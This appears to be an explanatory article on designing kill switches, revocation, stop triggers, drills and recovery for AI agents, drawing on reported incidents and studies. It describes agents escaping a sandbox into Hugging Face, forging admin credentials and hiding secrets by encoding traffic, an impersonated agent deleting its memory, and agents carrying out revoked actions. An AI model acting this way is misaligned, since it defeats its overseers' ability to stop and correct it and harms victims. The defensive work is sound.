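Revocation can also come after someone has approved an action but before the agent carries it out. Suppose a manager approves a payment and then withdraws the approval while the agent is preparing the request. The agent's token is still valid and the invoice has not changed, so a payment service that checks only the token and the invoice will still make the payment.

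Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found related failures, all since fixed, in 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the agent's action went beyond its approval. In the other five, an approval still worked after the facts behind it had changed, such as when someone had rewritten an approved script.

He proposes that the service recheck the agent's authority as part of the operation that makes the change permanent. The approval must still be valid, cover that exact action and be based on facts that are still true. If a separate system manages approvals, it can issue a single-use permit that expires quickly, which the service uses up as it makes the change.

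The service must check that a single approval meets all these conditions. Suppose one valid approval covers a payment to a supplier's old bank account, and a second covered the new account but the manager has withdrawn it. A service that checks separately for a valid approval and for one that matches the new account will find both and make the payment. Santos-Grueiro's method rejects the payment because neither approval meets both conditions.

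One test used coding agents that had permission to publish software until the researcher revoked it. The agents ran GPT, Fable and Sonnet models. The publishing service accepted all 12 releases whose permission had been revoked when it checked only the software and its destination, but none when it also rechecked the agent's permission. The recheck added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

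This is the strongest protection for actions such as payments, because a revocation recorded before the final check stops the action even if the agent still has a working token. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee covers only actions that go through a protected service, and only if the service's rules include every relevant fact. Revocation cannot retrieve information the agent has already disclosed. Builders also cannot rely on the agent to check for itself. In a related test where the models were not told of the change, all five mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised actions, even when they could have looked up the new status.

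### Why revocation also needs a halt

An agent that loses one credential can keep working and look for another way to finish its task. In Santos-Grueiro's test, the agents responded to 11 of the 12 blocked releases by publishing to a staging site instead. This was the right response because their instructions allowed it, but a rogue agent could use the same persistence to find a route nobody had approved.

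If the payment agent loses only its access token, it could still email a supplier to promise payment or ask another agent to make the purchase. The operator should halt both processes and revoke their payment tokens at the same time. The harness may still need to check whether the last payment went through and record the result. It can do this with a separate credential that can read payment statuses and update the accounts but cannot make payments. The agent should never have access to this credential, and the operator should revoke it when the harness finishes or reaches its ten-second deadline.

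## Deciding to stop, testing the switch and recovering

A fast switch helps little if nobody orders the stop promptly. Suppose the payment agent makes unauthorised purchases for 15 minutes before anyone notices, and people take five more to decide to stop it. At 12 calls a minute, it has made 240 calls before the order, and a halt that takes ten seconds adds only two. Noticing the problem a minute earlier would prevent 12 calls, while halving the halt time would prevent one.

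If the operator relies on revocation alone and it is slow, the agent can still make hundreds of calls before it loses access. But once the harness can halt the agent in seconds, a builder gains more from faster detection and decisions than from a faster switch.

### What should trigger a stop

Automatic stops work best for signals that have almost no innocent explanation. The payment agent never needs to edit its own logs, touch the stop flag or use a credential it wasn't given, so a single attempt should halt it and revoke its access. OpenAI is drawing up triggers of this kind for its research agents, including attempts to get around a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

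The unauthorised subscription renewal is harder to catch because the vendor and the amount are both within the rules. The harness could check whether each payment matches a purchase order that a person raised. The renewal has no purchase order, so this check would catch it before any money moved, but it would also catch legitimate bills that never had one.

Even a low rate of false alarms can stop an agent often. If an agent makes 12 calls a minute and a rule wrongly flags one call in 1,000, the rule stops the agent about once every 83 minutes of work. If a person then needs 20 minutes to clear each alarm, the agent spends almost a fifth of its time stopped. Staff may respond by loosening the rule or approving restarts without checking the alarms.

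A milder first response reduces this disruption. The harness can hold the suspicious payment, page the engineer on call and let ordinary payments continue. If nobody answers within five minutes, it stops the agent. This approach suits a doubtful invoice, but an agent that has tried to disable its own controls should not keep working while someone investigates.

OpenAI now uses a similar default. It expects staff paged by a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end test runs automatically if nobody responds. Stopping when in doubt is the right default, but 30 minutes is too long for the payment agent, which could make 360 calls in that time.

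### Who may stop an agent

Permission to stop a machine does not ensure that anyone will stop it. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, but Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of one in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later.

For a business agent, the company should name a person on each shift who is expected to stop it if it misbehaves, and promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary. More people can have permission to stop the agent than to restart it. But if stopping the agent could itself do serious harm, the person who gives the order needs to understand the operation.

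The system also has to verify who is giving the order. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) reports a test of an agent that made this judgment itself. A researcher on the chat service Discord changed their display name to that of the agent's owner, "Chris". In a channel where the agent had already refused this person's requests, it noticed that the account's permanent user ID did not match the owner's and refused again. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name.

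The team wrote in its summary that the agent then complied with an order to shut down, but in a caption it wrote only that the agent had begun preparing to. The agent also deleted its memory files and reassigned administrative access. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

In another test, an outsider persuaded the agent to follow an online rulebook that the outsider could edit. The outsider added a "Security Test Day" on which the agent was supposed to make other agents shut down, and the agent tried to do this by emailing one of them. If an agent accepts stop orders from other agents, anyone who manipulates one of those agents can therefore stop it.

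Released software has had the display-name flaw too. According to IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026), the agent platform OpenClaw recognised trusted users by their display names. A patch quickly fixed this on Telegram, but the flaw remained on Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams.

Checking the permanent user ID would have defeated the trick on Discord, but a stop order should not depend on the model's judgment. The person giving the order should sign in to a separate control service with their own account and a second factor, such as a security key. The service checks that they are allowed to stop this agent, sets the flag, starts revocation and records who gave the order and why. It also needs an emergency login that works when the company's usual sign-in system is down.

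Other agents can raise an alarm through this service without being allowed to issue the stop command. The command should not delete anything or change who controls the agent, so that an impostor who manages to issue it can interrupt the agent but cannot destroy the evidence.

### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of incidents is based on reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify about 1,400 incidents using fixed definitions. He then excluded those in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

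The system was stopped in 241 incidents but not in the other 972. Only 32 of the stops were technical cutoffs that acted in real time. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers. In 340 of the incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or the legal authority for it was missing.

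Perez's finding that agentic systems mostly lacked the technology rests on 35 incidents. The gap was technical in 30 of them, of which 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Six is too few to conclude much about agents that pay invoices, and Perez describes the breakdown as exploratory.

The coding is also uncertain. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements under preset rules and decided the agentic cases himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

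The database mostly records things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm may never enter it, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often kill switches fail. The 340 unused stops are more useful to a builder because they suggest that having a switch often isn't enough. However, the distinction between an unused stop and a missing one was among the hardest to code.

### Agents beyond the operator's reach

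OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were exchanging messages through an internal software package server. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' traffic overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The managers leading the response did not yet know about the message board, even though responders had found it in June. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in the same server.

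Hugging Face was also slow to recognise the attack. Its security tools produced warnings, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents' activity there ended on 13 July after the security team cut their network access. Three days later, the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It still did not know which model was behind the attack.

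On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The next day, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems before the two teams made contact.

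A victim can therefore stop an agent without knowing who runs it, but only on the victim's own systems. Six days after Hugging Face cut off the agents, others were still gaining privileges inside OpenAI's network.

*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, offers a way to plan for this problem. It divides possible stops into levels, from chips and data centres to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", who can carry out the stop and may not be the company that built the AI. Whoever orders a stop needs to know where the incident started, which action would end it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to check that it worked.

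In the July incident, the levels looked like this:

| Where to intervene | Who controlled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's network and credentials | Hugging Face | Activity there ended on 13 July |
| The package server | OpenAI | Went offline on 5 July but was back within a day; OpenAI blocked the agents' access to it on 20 July |
| The test runs | OpenAI | Stopped by 20 July |
| The models | OpenAI | Reported shut down by 23 July, but another copy turned up on 29 July |

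The last row shows why it matters to verify a shutdown, since OpenAI found the remaining copy six days after the reported shutdown. An operator should prepare a similar table in advance, with an emergency contact for every provider the agent depends on.

### Stopping other people's web agents

A website's owner can't reach the harness of an agent that someone else runs. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether text on the site could stop the agent instead. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for weaknesses, and places a stop signal on the second page they visit.

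The best method used text designed to convince the agent that its task was illegitimate. Of the trials that reached the signal, it halted an average of 47.1% before any harmful action. The rate was 98.11% for one set-up with Grok-4.3, but averaged 16.4% for agents told in advance to ignore such signals.

The signal also stopped agents doing legitimate work. On a set of harmless tasks, it cut GPT-5.2's success rate from 78.66% to 22.00%. A handwritten stop command halted malicious agents almost as well, but with it legitimate agents completed only 0.80% of their tasks.

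These results are an upper bound for the signals tested, because the benchmark ensures that the agent sees them. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the models they used are no longer the strongest. A site owner might put such text on a few sensitive pages, but blocking the agent's account or network access is more reliable.

### Whether a kill switch can contain a capable agent

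The July incident supports the objection that kill switches cannot contain capable agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Revocation looked especially weak because some of the agents obtained a key for signing administrator tokens, which let them create new credentials whenever they needed them.

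The usual reply is that a kill switch is one of several layers of containment. OpenAI concluded that prevention, detection and mitigation controls must work independently, so an agent that defeats one does not defeat the rest. Hugging Face's response supports this, because cutting network access still worked after the agents had escaped OpenAI's sandbox.

The objection holds against anyone who treats the switch as a substitute for a secure sandbox. It does not show that the switch is useless, because OpenAI had a stop available on 27 June and chose not to use it. But layers of protection help only if they fail independently. If the agent can obtain the key that signs every token, the operator must replace that key as well as revoke the tokens.

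### A drill with pass criteria

A drill needs a copy of the agent, test accounts with no real money and someone who doesn't know when the drill will start. A simple program should replace the model and keep requesting payments whatever messages it receives. Otherwise, a cooperative model could stop when told to and make a broken switch look effective.

The operator should run the drill once with only the halt, once with only revocation and once with both. If the operator tests only the combination, a working halt could hide tokens that nobody revoked. OWASP sets no time limits, and the 30 minutes OpenAI allows its staff for judging an alert is too long here, so the company has to choose its own. These would be reasonable for the payment agent:

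| Measure | How to measure it | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the first planted payment to the alert | 1 minute |
| Time to decision | From the alert to the stop order | 5 minutes |
| Time to halt | From the order to the end of the last process | 10 seconds |
| Time to refusal | From the order to the last call accepted, at each service | 30 seconds |
| Actions completed after the order | Each service's own log, with both controls in use | At most one payment per process, with its outcome recorded |
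| Surviving sub-agents | Processes, queued jobs and valid tokens under the task identifier | None, immediately and an hour later |

The refusal test should continue until the old token would have expired, because a single refusal proves little. The check an hour later catches agents that restart automatically or resume work from a queue.

An agent that barely passes could still make 72 calls before the order, which is another reason to hold suspicious payments while someone decides. The company should also run a normal week's invoices through the triggers to count false stops, and check that the other programs using the mail key still work. It should repeat the drill whenever it changes the harness, the credential system or the agent's tools.

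### Quarantine

Once the agent stops, the operator should isolate it and preserve its memory, prompts, tool logs and software versions. The operator also needs to keep copies of the logs where the agent cannot alter or delete them. In the test by Shapira and colleagues, the impostor persuaded the agent to delete files that included its records of conversations.

Other agents must not be able to read the quarantined material either. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

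Shutting down one component can also disable a safeguard for another. Perez describes the 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where firefighters shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train. The engine had been maintaining pressure in the air brakes, and as that pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, where 47 people died. If a harness enforces limits on sub-agents or background jobs, the operator should stop them before shutting down the harness.

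Investigators may need AI to read the logs. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the commercial models it first tried refused to process the attack data. It instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. An operator who revokes only the credentials visible in plain text may miss most of them.

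### Repairing what the agent has done

Repairs should cover everything the agent did after the misbehaviour began, including what it did before anyone noticed. For the payment agent, that means all 240 calls before the order and any that followed. The company should compare the payment service's log with its own accounts, since the agent's records may be incomplete or false.

Pending payments come first because the company may still be able to cancel them. It can ask the supplier to refund completed payments and can cancel any contract the agent accepted. It cannot recall an email that someone has read, but it can send a correction. If the agent disclosed personal data, the company may have to notify the people affected.

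A person should approve each repair, because automatically reversing all 240 calls could cancel legitimate payments made in the same period. The stopped agent should not carry out any of the repairs. Each refund request or cancellation needs its own reference, as the original payments do.

### Returning the agent to service

OWASP requires fresh attestation, dependency checks and human approval before an agent returns to production. The attestation must be fresh because the payment agent's model, prompts or tools may have changed since it was last attested. But attestation cannot show that the approved version is safe. If a bad prompt in that version caused the purchases, the agent could pass with the same prompt still in place.

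The dependency check covers everything the agent relies on, including software packages, outside tools, stored memory and other agents. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows how a narrow check can fail. The company had blocked the flaw it knew about, but the agents found another in the same server. A better test would have checked whether the agents could still reach the internet by any route.

The person who approves the restart should see the cause, the repairs and the results of a new drill, and should not have a deadline that depends on the agent. OpenAI now plans to specify who may approve restoration as well as who may order a stop. Perez reviewed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none with a complete account of when a stopped system may resume.

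Aviation has a better model. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before they had established the cause of its two fatal crashes, and set no date for its return. They lifted the order in November 2020, once they had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The payment agent should also return only when it meets set conditions, however long that takes. It should start with new credentials and a low payment limit. A person should approve each purchase until the company has evidence that the repair worked.
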